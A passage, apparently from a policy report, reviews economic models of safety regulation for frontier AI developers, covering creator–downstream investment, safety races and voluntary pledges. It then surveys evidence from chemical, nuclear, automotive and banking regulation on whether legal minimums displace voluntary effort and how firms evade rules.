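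They also simulate a version in which the companies invest in performance as well as safety, and find that regulation can backfire there too. In their examples where only the downstream company must meet a minimum safety level, the creator invests in performance and leaves safety to the downstream company.

### Why companies might ask for a rule

A rule that binds both companies can raise both companies' profits. With safety minimums of 0.50 for the creator and 1.00 for the finished product, safety doubles and each company's profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.25.

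The two companies can't reach this outcome by trusting each other. If the creator invested 0.50 without a law, the downstream company would add its usual 0.25 and earn 0.3125, more than the 0.25 it would earn by keeping its promise. The creator would earn 0.125. It can foresee this, so it never makes the larger investment. The law makes the downstream company's promise credible, so Laufer and colleagues call it a commitment device.

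Their second theorem extends this result to any split that gives both companies a share. The regulator can raise both companies' profits by setting minimums slightly above what they would do on their own. Minimums of 0.35 and 0.70, for instance, would give each company a profit of 0.2275. But at minimums of 1.00 and 2.00 neither company makes a profit, and at higher minimums they would abandon the product.

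Laufer and colleagues think this may help explain why some companies openly call for regulation. Their model supports part of Anthropic and OpenAI's case for binding rules by showing that a company can want a law for reasons other than hurting its competitors. But the creator in the model needs protection from a business partner, while Anthropic says it needs protection from rivals. The two problems have a similar structure, but the model's result may not hold for rivals.

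A law can make a product safer even if it leaves no voluntary effort above the minimum. Each company does exactly what the law requires whether the minimum is 0.50 or 1.00, but the product is twice as safe at 1.00.

The laws on frontier models mostly avoid regulating only downstream companies, the arrangement that backfires in the formal model. SB 53 and the EU's duties for general-purpose models apply to the companies that create the models. A law that regulated only particular uses of AI, such as hiring or lending, would be closer to the arrangement that backfires. The EU regulates both creators and uses, which works best in the formal model, but a token duty for creators wouldn't be enough. If the downstream minimum is 0.40, a minimum of 0.10 for the creator still leaves the product's safety at 0.40. A minimum of 0.12 would make cutting back unprofitable, and the creator would return to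 0.25.

### A similar model without backfiring

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) reaches a more reassuring result. In its model, one provider sells access to its AI model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that want a customer chatbot. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers. The provider invests in safety first and then negotiates a fee with each agency. The agencies add further safety training and compete for customers. Under these assumptions, a legal minimum on safety work for either the provider or the agencies never lowers the total amount of safety work.

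Much of the difference comes from how the downstream firms respond to the provider. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the downstream firm voluntarily adds 0.25 to safety however much the provider has done. Tsoy's agencies top up the AI model's safety to a target, which depends on how much they lose from accidents. Suppose the target is 10. If the provider supplies 4, each agency adds 6, and if the provider supplies only 1, each adds 9. A legal minimum of 8 changes nothing, because the agencies would have reached 10 anyway. The provider could already leave the work to the agencies, so the law gives it no new opportunity to do so.

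The effect also depends on when the companies agree on payment. Laufer and colleagues have them divide the revenue before anyone invests, whereas Tsoy has the provider negotiate its fees afterwards. In Tsoy's model, if the law raises the minimum to 12, the provider's safety work saves each agency some of the expense of reaching it, and the provider can charge for part of that saving. It therefore invests at least as much as before. Tsoy also points out that Laufer and colleagues use a simpler cost function and leave out competition between downstream firms.

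Competition between the agencies has mixed effects on safety. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take sales from the others, so the agencies generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. But competition also reduces the profits that make safety work worth paying for. An additional agency tends to lower the total level of safety when there are few agencies and raise it when there are many. The increase occurs because one investment by the provider benefits all of its customers, so the investment is worth more to the provider when it has more customers.

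Which result applies to a real law depends on whether downstream firms would fill a gap in safety voluntarily. A travel agency has good reason to correct a chatbot that misleads its customers. It has much less reason to pay for safeguards against someone using the underlying model to build a weapon, since strangers would suffer most of the harm and might never trace it to the agency. Tsoy explicitly excludes catastrophic risks. Laufer and colleagues' model also fits them poorly, because it assumes that revenue rises with safety, and customers can't easily see how well a developer has guarded against a rare disaster.

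Tsoy also assumes perfect enforcement, with audits and fines large enough to make every firm comply. Firms can avoid the rule only by giving up the business. An overly strict minimum could drive the provider out of the market or lead the agencies to do without AI.

### A race for one large prize

The provider and the agencies depend on each other, whereas frontier developers are more often direct rivals. In another group of models, this rivalry is a race. In an early version by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, teams compete to build a powerful AI system first. Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield later analysed responsible AI development as a problem of cooperation between competing companies.

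*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) uses a model of a race to compare two ways of punishing recklessness. Two developers work towards a goal that takes a careful developer about 100 rounds to reach. Careful work costs money and proceeds at a speed of 1, while reckless work is faster and avoids that cost. The first to finish wins a prize of 10,000, which is shared if they tie. The developers also share a market income of 4 per round, which hardly matters compared with the prize. A reckless winner risks a disaster that wipes out everything it has gained.

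Suppose reckless development is 1.5 times as fast as careful development and carries a 50% risk of disaster. If we ignore the smaller sums, two careful developers each earn an average of 50 per round. Two reckless ones each average 37.5, because they finish sooner but lose everything half the time. If only one is reckless, it averages 75 and the careful one gets nothing. Each developer does better by being reckless whatever its rival does, so both end up with 37.5 when they could have had 50.

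The outcome changes with the risk of disaster. Han and colleagues find three zones, whose boundaries depend on the speed of reckless development, s:

- Below a risk of 1 − 1/s, recklessness pays for both developers, and the model treats it as useful innovation.
- Between 1 − 1/s and 1 − 1/(3s), both would be better off careful, but recklessness spreads anyway.
- Above 1 − 1/(3s), the danger is great enough that developers choose to be careful without any rule.

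The conflict zone runs from a disaster risk of about 33% to about 78% at a speed of 1.5, and from 50% to about 83% at a speed of 2. So the more time companies save by skipping safety work, the more dangerous the technology has to be before they voluntarily become careful.

The upper boundary arises because developers in the model tend to copy whoever is doing better. It is effectively the point at which care becomes the better choice for a developer that thinks its rival is equally likely to be careful or reckless. Han and colleagues report that the zone in which developers choose care without a rule disappears as more developers join the race.

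### Punishing recklessness or punishing broken pledges

One possible rule punishes all reckless development. In the model, a typical punishment cuts a reckless developer's speed from 1.5 to 0.5, half the speed of a careful one. This reduces recklessness in the conflict zone, but it also suppresses fast development in the low-risk zone, where the model counts speed as a benefit. A regulator could avoid that side effect by punishing recklessness only when the risk is high enough, but Han and colleagues doubt that anyone can measure the risk of a new technology early enough to do this.

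One proposal is to punish only broken pledges. Before the race, each developer may promise to be careful, and the promise takes effect only if its rival makes it too. A developer that declines can take any risks without punishment. If a developer promises and then cheats, its rival or an outside institution slows it down.

In the low-risk zone, most developers decline the pledge and go fast. In the lower part of the conflict zone, the most successful developers make the pledge, keep it and punish cheats. At higher risks, developers that are careful without any pledge dominate. Han (2022) finds in *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* that punishing broken pledges greatly reduces recklessness in the conflict zone, without the loss of useful speed that comes from punishing everyone.

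Pledges work in the model partly because the developers that make them are careful only with each other. At a 50% risk of disaster, if a developer refuses the pledge, its rival becomes reckless too and both get 37.5, instead of the 75 the developer would get by racing against a careful rival. Two developers that keep the pledge get 50 each, so refusing leaves a developer worse off. A developer might still gain by making the pledge and breaking it, so the punishment is essential. If punishing a cheat slows the punisher as much as it slows the cheat, some false pledges survive. A weaker penalty from an outside institution also reduces recklessness in the conflict zone less.

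This is some of the better theoretical support for voluntary agreements, but it supports only agreements with strong penalties. Companies can stay out of the White House Accord, as they can with the model's pledge. But a signatory that broke its word might face a slow FTC investigation, a much weaker penalty than the loss of two-thirds of its speed in the model. SB 53 also punishes broken promises, but its fines are small and, unlike the developers in the model, a large developer can't opt out. Han and colleagues think an international institution would probably have to punish cheats, because the race is international.

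The argument against punishing all recklessness is less convincing for catastrophic risks. In the model, a disaster takes away the reckless developer's own gains and harms nobody else. A 20% risk of disaster therefore counts as acceptable at a speed of 1.5, because two reckless developers then earn 60 each and two careful ones only 50. In a real catastrophe, other people would suffer most of the losses. Including those losses would shrink the low-risk zone, which is the main basis for leaving reckless developers unpunished.

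The way pledges work in the model is also less attractive when outsiders can get hurt, because one developer's refusal makes its careful rival reckless too. The escape clause that Karnofsky suggested for early pledges could have a similar effect. It protects a careful company from losing the race, but it could leave the public facing two reckless developers instead of one.

### What happens if one company can avoid the rule

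None of these models covers the case where one company can pay to avoid a binding rule while its competitor complies, but their formulas can still give a rough idea of the consequences.

Laufer and colleagues' example with minimums of 0.50 for the creator and 1.00 for the downstream company can be extended to let the downstream company avoid its duty. The downstream company earns 0.25 if it complies. If it avoids the rule, it adds only its usual 0.25 of safety and earns 0.3125 minus the cost of avoidance, so it will avoid the rule if that cost is less than 0.0625. The creator still has to invest 0.50 and earns 0.125, a third less than it earned with no law. The critics would be right that the company that complies suffers, but they would be wrong to conclude that the public is less safe, because the product's safety rises from 0.50 before the law to 0.75.

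An avoidable rule has a worse effect in the race. Suppose both developers would be reckless without a law, a reckless winner's system has a 50% chance of causing a disaster, and a new law makes only one developer careful. Before the law, each earned 37.5. Now the careful developer earns nothing and its reckless rival wins, earning 75, so the risk of disaster is still 50%. If the law had bound both, each would have earned 50 and the risk would have disappeared. A company that was already careful would have been losing before the law, so an avoidable rule would cost it little more than the paperwork.

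These examples have different results because the companies divide the rewards differently. In Laufer and colleagues' model, safety work by one company still improves a product that both sell. In the race, a careful developer that finishes second contributes nothing. The current market falls between the two, since several frontier developers earn large revenues at once and a company can lose some customers without losing them all. It would become more like the race if AI systems began to speed up their own development and a small lead grew into a decisive one. An avoidable rule would then do more damage to the companies that complied, which would give them a stronger case for making it hard to avoid.

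Even with these additions, the models don't cover the disputed case, in which rival frontier developers choose between complying with a binding rule and paying to get around it. Laufer and colleagues model a single creator, and Tsoy's main model has a single provider. Han and colleagues include rivals, but these can decline a pledge without penalty and never face a binding rule. A model of the disputed case would need at least two frontier developers that differ in how careful they are, a chance that the regulator catches the one that cheats, and customers who can only partly tell them apart. It would also have to let the careful developer cut its own safety work in response. The answer would depend heavily on how much avoidance costs compared with a careful company's paperwork and on how much of the market a faster rival takes, neither of which outsiders can easily observe.

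## Whether a legal minimum displaces effort above it: evidence from other industries

Critics of binding rules predict that careful AI companies will cut their safety work back to the legal minimum. The formal models can't test this prediction because they assume how companies respond. It can be tested against older industries' records of toxic emissions, factory accidents and compliance with pollution law, and against economists' experiments on how people react to fines.

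This evidence concerns three effects that people often confuse. A rule can crowd out people's own reasons for behaving well, which is a reason to avoid a legal minimum. Inspection can turn a promise on paper into a change in practice, which is a reason to have one. The threat of a rule can produce voluntary effort before any law exists, but this could count for or against a legal minimum, because passing the law may remove the threat.

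### Fines and late parents

The best-known evidence of crowding out comes from day-care centres. *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) followed ten private centres in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks in 1998. The centres closed at 4 p.m., and a teacher had to stay when parents came late. For the first four weeks, the researchers only counted late pick-ups. They then introduced a fine at six randomly chosen centres but not at the other four. Parents who came more than ten minutes late owed 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child, which was added to their monthly bill of 1,400 shekels. A babysitter cost 15 to 20 shekels an hour. The centres cancelled the fine after 12 weeks.

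| Average late pick-ups per centre per week | Before the fine (weeks 1–4) | During the fine (weeks 5–16) | After the fine (weeks 17–20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Late pick-ups doubled at the centres with the fine and stayed high after it ended, but changed little at the others. *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2005) repeated the design at ten centres, tracked individual families, and found the same pattern. The increase was largest among families who had often been late before the fine.

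Gneezy and Rustichini offered two explanations but couldn't choose between them. The first is that parents learned from the fine how serious the consequences of lateness could be. The contract didn't mention lateness, so they may have feared that a centre would eventually do something drastic, such as expel the child. Once the fine was introduced, they knew that the worst consequence was 10 shekels, and they still knew this after it ended. The second is that the fine changed which social norm applied. Parents had seen the teacher's extra time as a favour that they shouldn't abuse, and the fine turned it into a service they could buy. This explains the increase in lateness well, but the researchers had to add a further norm, "Once a commodity, always a commodity," to explain why lateness stayed high.

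The effect doesn't appear everywhere. Online survey respondents who imagined the same situation expected a fine to make them more punctual. A French city that fined late parents did not see the increase in lateness that Haifa did. Its fine rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and the city could ultimately exclude the child. Gneezy and Rustichini themselves expected that a large enough fine would reduce lateness.

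Bowles and Polanía-Reyes (2012), in *Economic Incentives and Social Preferences*, reviewed 50 experiments on how fines and payments affect people's willingness to act for others. Crowding out was common. The opposite, in which an incentive strengthens people's own motives, also occurred but less often. They found evidence for four causes:

- The incentive reveals something unflattering about whoever imposed it, such as greed or distrust.
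- It suggests that self-interest is appropriate in the situation.
- It makes people feel controlled.
- It changes the values people learn over time.

An incentive can crowd out voluntary effort and still increase total effort. Suppose a fine gives people a selfish reason to do 10 more units of a useful task, but weakens their sense of duty so that they do 4 fewer. On net, they do 6 more units than before. The fine backfires only if the loss exceeds the gain, as seems to have happened in Haifa.

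It is also unclear how long the damage lasts. In the eight laboratory experiments reported in *Incentive Contracts Crowd Out Voluntary Cooperation* (2024), people who had worked under incentive contracts cooperated less even after the contracts ended. In *Payment for ecosystem services and crowding of conservation behavior*, Steimanis pooled data from experiments on 2,894 farmers, fishers and other people who live off natural resources. Payments increased conservation while they lasted, and after they stopped, people on average conserved no less than they would have if they had never been paid. Steimanis warns that people may decide differently outside the experiments.

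### Why a company may not react like a parent

A late parent at a day-care centre has to face a teacher who is doing the parent a favour, whereas a company often does voluntary safety work for commercial reasons, such as attracting staff, reassuring customers or avoiding lawsuits. A fine doesn't remove those reasons. Companies, unlike the parents, also compete with each other, and the same law may hold back a company's rivals.

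People inside companies have consciences, and they can resent being controlled. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes report that after the Boston Fire Department replaced unlimited paid sick leave with a 15-day limit, the number of sick days firefighters claimed rose from 6,432 to 13,431 the following year. Safety engineers who do more than their job requires might react similarly if a compliance department replaced their judgement with a checklist.

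The information explanation applies more easily to companies because it doesn't depend on guilt. A company that doesn't know how officials would respond to a serious failure has reason to be careful. If a new law sets a low maximum fine and officials treat it as the whole response, the company learns that it would pay little for a failure. This is a reason to avoid small fines or to keep stronger measures available alongside them, but a much weaker objection to a law that lets officials close a plant.

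IZA World of Labor's *Incentives for prosocial activities* finds that incentives often encourage socially useful behaviour but may draw attention away from other valuable activities. For a company, this would mean moving staff from unregulated safety work to the tasks that inspectors check. Engineers could then have less time for the unregulated work even if they cared about it as much as before.

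### Responsible Care, a promise without inspection

The chemical industry is the most studied case of companies regulating themselves. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. The main American trade association responded with Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to adopt. It consisted of ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices between them. The codes required companies to keep reducing waste but didn't specify by how much. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and the association expelled nobody for falling short.

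King and Lenox published the first large test, *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, in 2000. They compared the association's members with other chemical companies from 1987 to 1996, using data on 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms. American plants above a certain size must report their toxic emissions to the government, so the researchers didn't have to rely on what companies told the association. They weighted each chemical by how dangerous a spill would be, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business.

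Companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to be members of the programme. After it began, members improved more slowly than non-members. Total emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the period, but members cut theirs no faster than they had before 1990, while non-members began cutting theirs faster. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn public attention to the companies outside it.

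King and Lenox are more confident that the programme didn't speed up improvement than that it slowed it down. Members' slower improvement was no longer statistically significant when they used a method that looks at how companies changed as they joined or left. Few companies did either, so the method had little data to draw on. Members may also have reported their emissions more honestly, which would have made them look dirtier.

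In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to account for companies choosing whether to join Responsible Care, which commits all of a member's plants. Suppose Dow Chemical faces political pressure to clean up a plant in New Jersey. That gives it more reason to join, which would also commit its plant in Louisiana. Since the pressure in New Jersey shouldn't directly affect emissions in Louisiana, they could use differences in such pressure to estimate how membership itself affected emissions there. The method fails if Dow copies cleaner technology from one plant to the other.

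In data on 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001, membership didn't reduce pollution relative to the number of employees. In some versions of the analysis, members' toxicity-weighted air pollution rose by 7–9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. The final estimates in 2013, from a larger sample, showed that membership increased a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants, while the average plant was cutting pollution by 4% a year.

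The same researchers also studied accidents at 2,963 plants over the same years (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013, *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*). They estimated that membership prevented about three accidents per 100 plants a year, a reduction of 69%. A second method, which matched members with similar non-members, put the reduction at only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants.

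Companies' own interests could explain why accidents fell while pollution didn't. An explosion destroys equipment, injures staff and stops production, so a company gains from learning to prevent one. But routine pollution mostly harms the people who live nearby. If this is right, voluntary programmes work best on risks that already threaten the company, and legal duties matter most where other people bear the harm.

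### When the law caught up

Responsible Care is also a rare example of law overtaking voluntary practice, since most of the programme was no longer voluntary by 2002. Laws and regulations covered 13% of its activities in 1988 and 75% by 2002, according to figures cited in *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013).

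Later events partly support the fear that a legal minimum displaces effort above it. Companies began to distance themselves from the programme because, once they had adopted its practices, they had nothing further to achieve in it. But the association responded to the law by asking its members to do more than the legal minimum. In 2002 it announced a new management system and required members to have independent auditors certify it. The certification scheme began in 2005, and members had to complete their first audits by the end of 2007. We can't tell from one trade association's decision how companies generally respond.

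Vidovic and colleagues used data from 1995 to 2010 to compare members' plants with other chemical plants before and after certification began. In preliminary results, members' emissions fell relative to non-members' after 2005. However, members still polluted more, and the yearly rate at which their emissions declined did not change significantly relative to non-members'. The benefit may not have been clearer because the auditors checked that a company had a system for setting and pursuing environmental goals, but didn't require any particular level of emissions. The companies also hired the auditors, who might therefore have been lenient.

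### Volunteering to prevent a stricter law

Companies sometimes regulate themselves because they expect the government to act if they don't. John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett modelled this in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000). In their model, citizens who want a law have to pay to organise and lobby for it. If companies voluntarily give citizens part of what they want, the campaign may no longer be worth its cost.

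An example with invented numbers shows how much companies would volunteer. Suppose a law would cut pollution by 10 units, each worth $1 million to nearby residents, and a successful campaign for the law would cost the residents $4 million. If companies do nothing, the residents gain $6 million by campaigning. If companies voluntarily cut 6 units, the law would add only 4 more, worth $4 million, so the residents would gain nothing by campaigning. The companies therefore stop at 6. If the campaign cost $7 million, they could stop at 3.

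The residents gain $6 million from either the voluntary cut or the law, after subtracting the $4 million they would have spent campaigning for the law. But pollution is 4 units higher under the voluntary cut. The example also shows why a weak threat of legislation produces little effort. Anything that makes legislation harder to pass, such as a likely veto, lets companies prevent it with a smaller voluntary cut.

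The effect of passing the law depends on whether a stricter one could follow. In the example, companies cut 6 units under the threat of a law, and the law raises the cut to 10. If it had required only 5, companies might have dropped from 6 to 5 once the campaign was over, unless residents could credibly start another. A legal minimum is therefore most likely to displace voluntary effort when it is set below current practice.

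Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett also tested the idea with data on toxic releases in American states. They used membership of conservation groups to measure how easily citizens could organise, and found that companies reduced their releases more where the threat of regulation was greater. The result fits the model, but it could have other causes, since a state with many conservationists may also have stricter officials and customers who avoid polluters.

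Avoiding a law benefits the whole industry, including companies that did nothing to prevent it. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, notes that the whole industry often suffers when it fails to regulate itself, which gives each company a reason to leave the work to others. The threat of a law should therefore work better on a few large companies than on hundreds of small ones. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger cite a theoretical study in which enough companies reduce pollution to keep a voluntary programme credible, even though others do nothing.

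Governments can also offer companies relief from existing rules. In Mexico's Clean Industry Program, for example, a company certified as "clean" can effectively delay inspections and possible fines (Vidovic and Khanna, 2011). A careful company may deserve this relief, but if certification is easy to get, a careless company can join to keep inspectors away.

### The dispute over the 33/50 programme

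In one of the largest tests of voluntary pollution cuts, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) invited companies in 1991 to reduce their releases of 17 toxic chemicals. The programme, called 33/50, aimed to cut national releases from 1988 levels by 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995. Companies faced no penalty for refusing or for missing a target. About 1,300 took part, and the country reached the 50% goal a year early.

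Madhu Khanna and Lisa Damon, in *EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program* (1999), found that participation led to a significant fall in chemical companies' toxic releases between 1991 and 1993, even after they adjusted for differences between companies that joined and those that didn't. Participation reduced companies' immediate return on investment but improved their expected long-term profits. Companies were more likely to join if they could gain public recognition or avoid future legal liability and regulatory costs. The programme's apparent success may therefore have come partly from the binding rules around it.

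Martina Vidovic and Neha Khanna later disputed that the programme itself had caused the decline. One reason for doubt is that the EPA measured progress from 1988 but launched the programme in 1991, so three years of earlier cuts counted towards its goals. The Clean Air Act also already required companies to phase out two of the 17 chemicals, which damage the ozone layer. When Shanti Gamper-Rabindran excluded those two in a 2006 study, the programme no longer appeared to reduce emissions in the chemical industry.

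Vidovic and colleagues list several later studies on each side of the disagreement. Still, the case of the ozone chemicals shows that a voluntary programme can easily get credit for what a law achieved.

### Inspection and promises

In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied when companies keep a promise to police themselves. They used records from 1993 to 2003 on American industrial plants covered by the Clean Air Act. Some plants had told the EPA they would look for and report their own violations. Short and Toffel asked whether these plants then complied with the law better than others.

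Plants were more likely to keep their promises when inspectors closely watched them and their competitors, so close inspection supported voluntary effort. They were less likely to do so if they had promised after being explicitly threatened with punishment, or if they had a poor record of compliance. The weaker follow-through after threats looks somewhat like crowding out, but companies that promise only when threatened may have cared less about compliance from the start. Short and Toffel concluded that self-policing can't replace ordinary enforcement. The results for plants with poor records support this conclusion, since those plants most needed to improve.

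In *Enforcement and Over-Compliance* (2008), Jay Shimshack and Michael Ward looked more directly at effort above the legal minimum. They studied American pulp and paper mills, many of which discharged less pollution than their permits allowed. These mills cut their discharges further when regulators fined other mills, which they shouldn't have done if a legal limit drew companies towards it. A likely reason is that discharges vary from day to day, so a mill that wants to avoid a fine keeps a margin below the limit and widens it when fines become more likely. The mills made these extra cuts because of the law, so the cuts were voluntary only in the sense that the law didn't require them.

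The nuclear industry had a stronger arrangement than Responsible Care. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, American operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sends teams to evaluate plants. It works alongside the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the plants and can shut them down. King and Lenox report that INPO had twice shown the NRC its assessment of a plant. The NRC then made its own inspection and in one case ordered a shutdown.

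Joseph Rees, a political scientist who studied the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), credited it with greatly reducing the risk of accidents. He called the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The nuclear power industry also had few companies, and government regulation limited competition between them, so a careful operator was less likely to lose business to a careless one. It is therefore hard to separate the effect of INPO's inspections from the effects of the NRC's powers and weak competition. INPO's success also doesn't show that an industry can do without a regulator, because INPO could always turn to the NRC.

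In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, Andrew King draws a similar lesson from several industries. He writes that effective self-regulation programmes rely on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government regulation, and that the more successful ones often have third parties check compliance.

### How far the comparisons can be trusted

Companies choose whether to join a voluntary programme, and this affects nearly every comparison above. The programme looks better than it is if companies join to get credit for pollution cuts they had already planned, and worse if companies in trouble join for help or protection. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note that nobody could know in advance which kind of company would be more common in Responsible Care. They concluded that the programme mostly attracted companies that had more difficulty cutting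 pollution.

Statistical methods can reduce this problem but not remove it. The two estimates of accidents prevented by Responsible Care came from the same researchers and differed by a factor of more than four. INPO is harder to evaluate because every company joined at about the same time, leaving no non-members for comparison.

The day-care study assigned fines to centres at random, which avoided self-selection. It is good evidence that a small fine can crowd out voluntary restraint, but it covered only parents. For companies, the strongest evidence is that inspection makes promises more reliable. The studies of Short and Toffel's plants, the paper mills and the nuclear operators all support this, and the poor emissions record of Responsible Care before certification is consistent with it. The evidence that threats produce effort is weaker, because researchers have to infer the threat from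 measures such as membership of conservation groups.

Almost none of these studies compares the same companies with and without a legal minimum. Most compare members and non-members of a voluntary programme while the same laws bind both. They can show whether a voluntary promise adds anything to the law, but they provide much less evidence of how the law affects voluntary effort. The most direct evidence of that comes from paper mills, where stricter enforcement increased effort above the minimum. The mills had a numerical limit, and regulators could measure their discharges, so this finding may not apply to a law whose requirements are vague or hard to check.

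## What happened where other industries avoided binding rules

American paper mills couldn't easily avoid their pollution permits, because a mill stays where it is and regulators can measure what it discharges. Companies in several other industries could avoid their rules more easily, and economists have studied how they did so. Critics of avoidable rules predict that careful companies lower their standards once rivals find a way around the rules. The cases below don't test that prediction as well as they could, because researchers usually measure the avoidance but not how careful companies respond to it.

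### Cars that counted as trucks

In 1975, after an oil embargo, Congress ordered fuel economy standards that set a minimum average for the new vehicles each manufacturer sold. Light trucks, then mostly pickups and vans used for work, had a lower target. By the late 1990s, a manufacturer's cars had to average 27.5 miles per gallon and its light trucks only 20.7. Manufacturers therefore benefited from selling family vehicles that legally counted as trucks.

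Yew and colleagues give the example of a small Chrysler from 2001, evidently the PT Cruiser. They say Chrysler chose the distance between the wheels so that the vehicle would count as a light truck, then imported it as a passenger car to avoid a tax on imported trucks and tore out the rear seats. The import claim appears to be a mix-up with Ford, which shipped Transit Connect vans from Turkey with rear seats and removed the seats after customs. An appeals court ruled against Ford in 2019, and in 2024 the company agreed to pay $365 million.

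Light trucks grew from about a fifth of new American vehicles in the late 1970s to about half by the early 2000s. Cheap petrol and a taste for sport utility vehicles explain part of this growth, so the rule can't have caused all of it. The rule was harder on manufacturers that specialised in ordinary cars, because fewer of their vehicles qualified for the easier standard for light trucks. Toyota and Honda, whose cars comfortably beat the standard for cars, also added sport utility vehicles in the 1990s. They may have been copying rivals that used the easier standard, or responding to customer demand. Regulators reclassified many two-wheel-drive sport utility vehicles as cars from the 2011 model year, so fewer vehicles qualified for the easier standard.

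### The laboratory and the road

European carmakers got around an emissions rule without changing the kind of vehicle they sold. In 2007 the EU announced a limit on the average carbon dioxide emissions of each manufacturer's new cars, and phased it in between 2012 and 2015. No manufacturer met the limit when it was announced, and one that changed nothing would have faced an average fine of €1,250 per car. Laboratories measured official emissions by driving a car on rollers through a fixed series of speeds. Carmakers paid the laboratories and could prepare the cars. To lower the result, they removed side mirrors and optional equipment, taped over seams and over-inflated the tyres.

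Reynaert and Sallee (2019), in *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?*, measured the effect with data from fuel cards. Dutch drivers, mostly in company cars, swiped a card when they filled up and typed in their mileage, so the researchers could work out how much fuel each car really used. They analysed 24 million refuellings by 266,000 drivers between 2004 and 2015, and calculated:

gap = (fuel used on the road − official figure) ÷ official figure

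The gap between laboratory and road fuel consumption rose from around 12% for the oldest cars in the data to almost 55% for 2014 models. Ordinary driving and mistyped mileages account for some of the early gap, so the rise is more informative than the level. The rise persisted when Reynaert and Sallee compared versions of the same model and adjusted for season and distance driven. Allowing for the age of the car reduced it from about 41 percentage points to 34. They estimate that about 65% of the fuel savings measured in the laboratory since the policy began did not occur on the road. Road consumption still fell slightly, from 6.5 litres per 100 kilometres for cars released in 2008 to 5.9 for those released in 2014.

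In Reynaert and Sallee's simulations, car buyers were better off when manufacturers gamed the test than if every manufacturer had complied honestly. An honest manufacturer has to sell more small, efficient cars and fewer of the cars its customers prefer. Gaming the test avoids some of that cost, and in the simulations part of the saving reaches buyers as lower prices. Buyers who trust the official figure also choose cars that use more fuel than they expect, but over a wide range of assumptions this loss is about a tenth of their gain from lower prices. The public lost emission cuts worth about $1.2 billion a year across Europe from 2010 to 2014, but customers who benefit from gaming have little reason to punish it, even if they find out.

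All ten brands with the most data had a much larger gap after 2009 than before 2007. The study therefore has no honest manufacturer whose standards the researchers could follow, and it can't show whether some brands started gaming the test because others already had. Reynaert and Sallee did calculate that, if all other carmakers are honest, the emissions rule roughly triples what a single carmaker gains by gaming the test. This supports the critics' account of the pressure on careful firms, but it comes from a simulation rather than from carmakers' observed decisions.

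### Volkswagen's defeat device

Volkswagen broke the law outright. Its diesel cars contained software, called a defeat device, that detected when a car was being tested and only then ran the full controls on nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit. In September 2015 Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

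Researchers at West Virginia University had found the discrepancy in 2014 by using portable equipment to measure emissions from three diesel cars on ordinary roads. The two Volkswagens far exceeded the limit, while the third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within it. That year, Mazda postponed a diesel car for the American market because it could not yet meet the emission rules and still perform as customers expected. These examples suggest that some rivals followed the American rule and lost sales to a company that cheated. But there are only two of them, and investigators later found high road emissions in diesel cars from many manufacturers in Europe, where the law had wider exceptions.

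The scandal cost Volkswagen more than $30 billion in fines, compensation and repairs, or about $2,700 for each car with the software. Volkswagen paid much of that in the United States, which had only about 5% of the cars. In 2017 Europe introduced a more realistic laboratory test, along with road tests for pollutants such as nitrogen oxides. New cars there now also carry meters that record their fuel use. In 2024 the European Commission reported that petrol and diesel cars registered in 2021 emitted about 20% more carbon dioxide on the road than in the new test. Plug-in hybrids emitted about three and a half times their official figure, largely because drivers charged them less often than the test assumed. The new test narrowed the gap for petrol and diesel cars but left a larger one for plug-in hybrids, which manufacturers had good reason to promote.

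### Bank lending that moved outside the rule

A capital requirement makes a bank fund a minimum share of its lending with shareholders' money, which can absorb losses, instead of borrowed money. Between 1998 and 2007, Britain's Financial Services Authority set a separate requirement for each bank. The requirements ranged from 8% to 23% of a bank's assets, weighted for risk, and averaged 11%. Foreign banks' subsidiaries in Britain had to meet these requirements, but their branches followed the home country's rule, typically 8%.

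*Does Macro-Prudential Regulation Leak?* (Aiyar, Calomiris and Wieladek, 2014) compared 104 regulated banks with 173 foreign branches. When regulated banks' requirements rose, they lent less, and branches that served the same parts of the economy lent more. The regulator based its decisions mostly on how a bank organised and reported its business, not on its recent lending, so the researchers could treat changes in the requirement as a cause of later changes in lending.

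For each percentage point that higher requirements took off the growth of regulated banks' lending, the growth of branches' lending rose by about three points. The average branch lent only £630 million a quarter, compared with £9.5 billion at the average regulated bank, but there were more branches. Aiyar and colleagues combined these figures to estimate how much of the lost lending the branches replaced:

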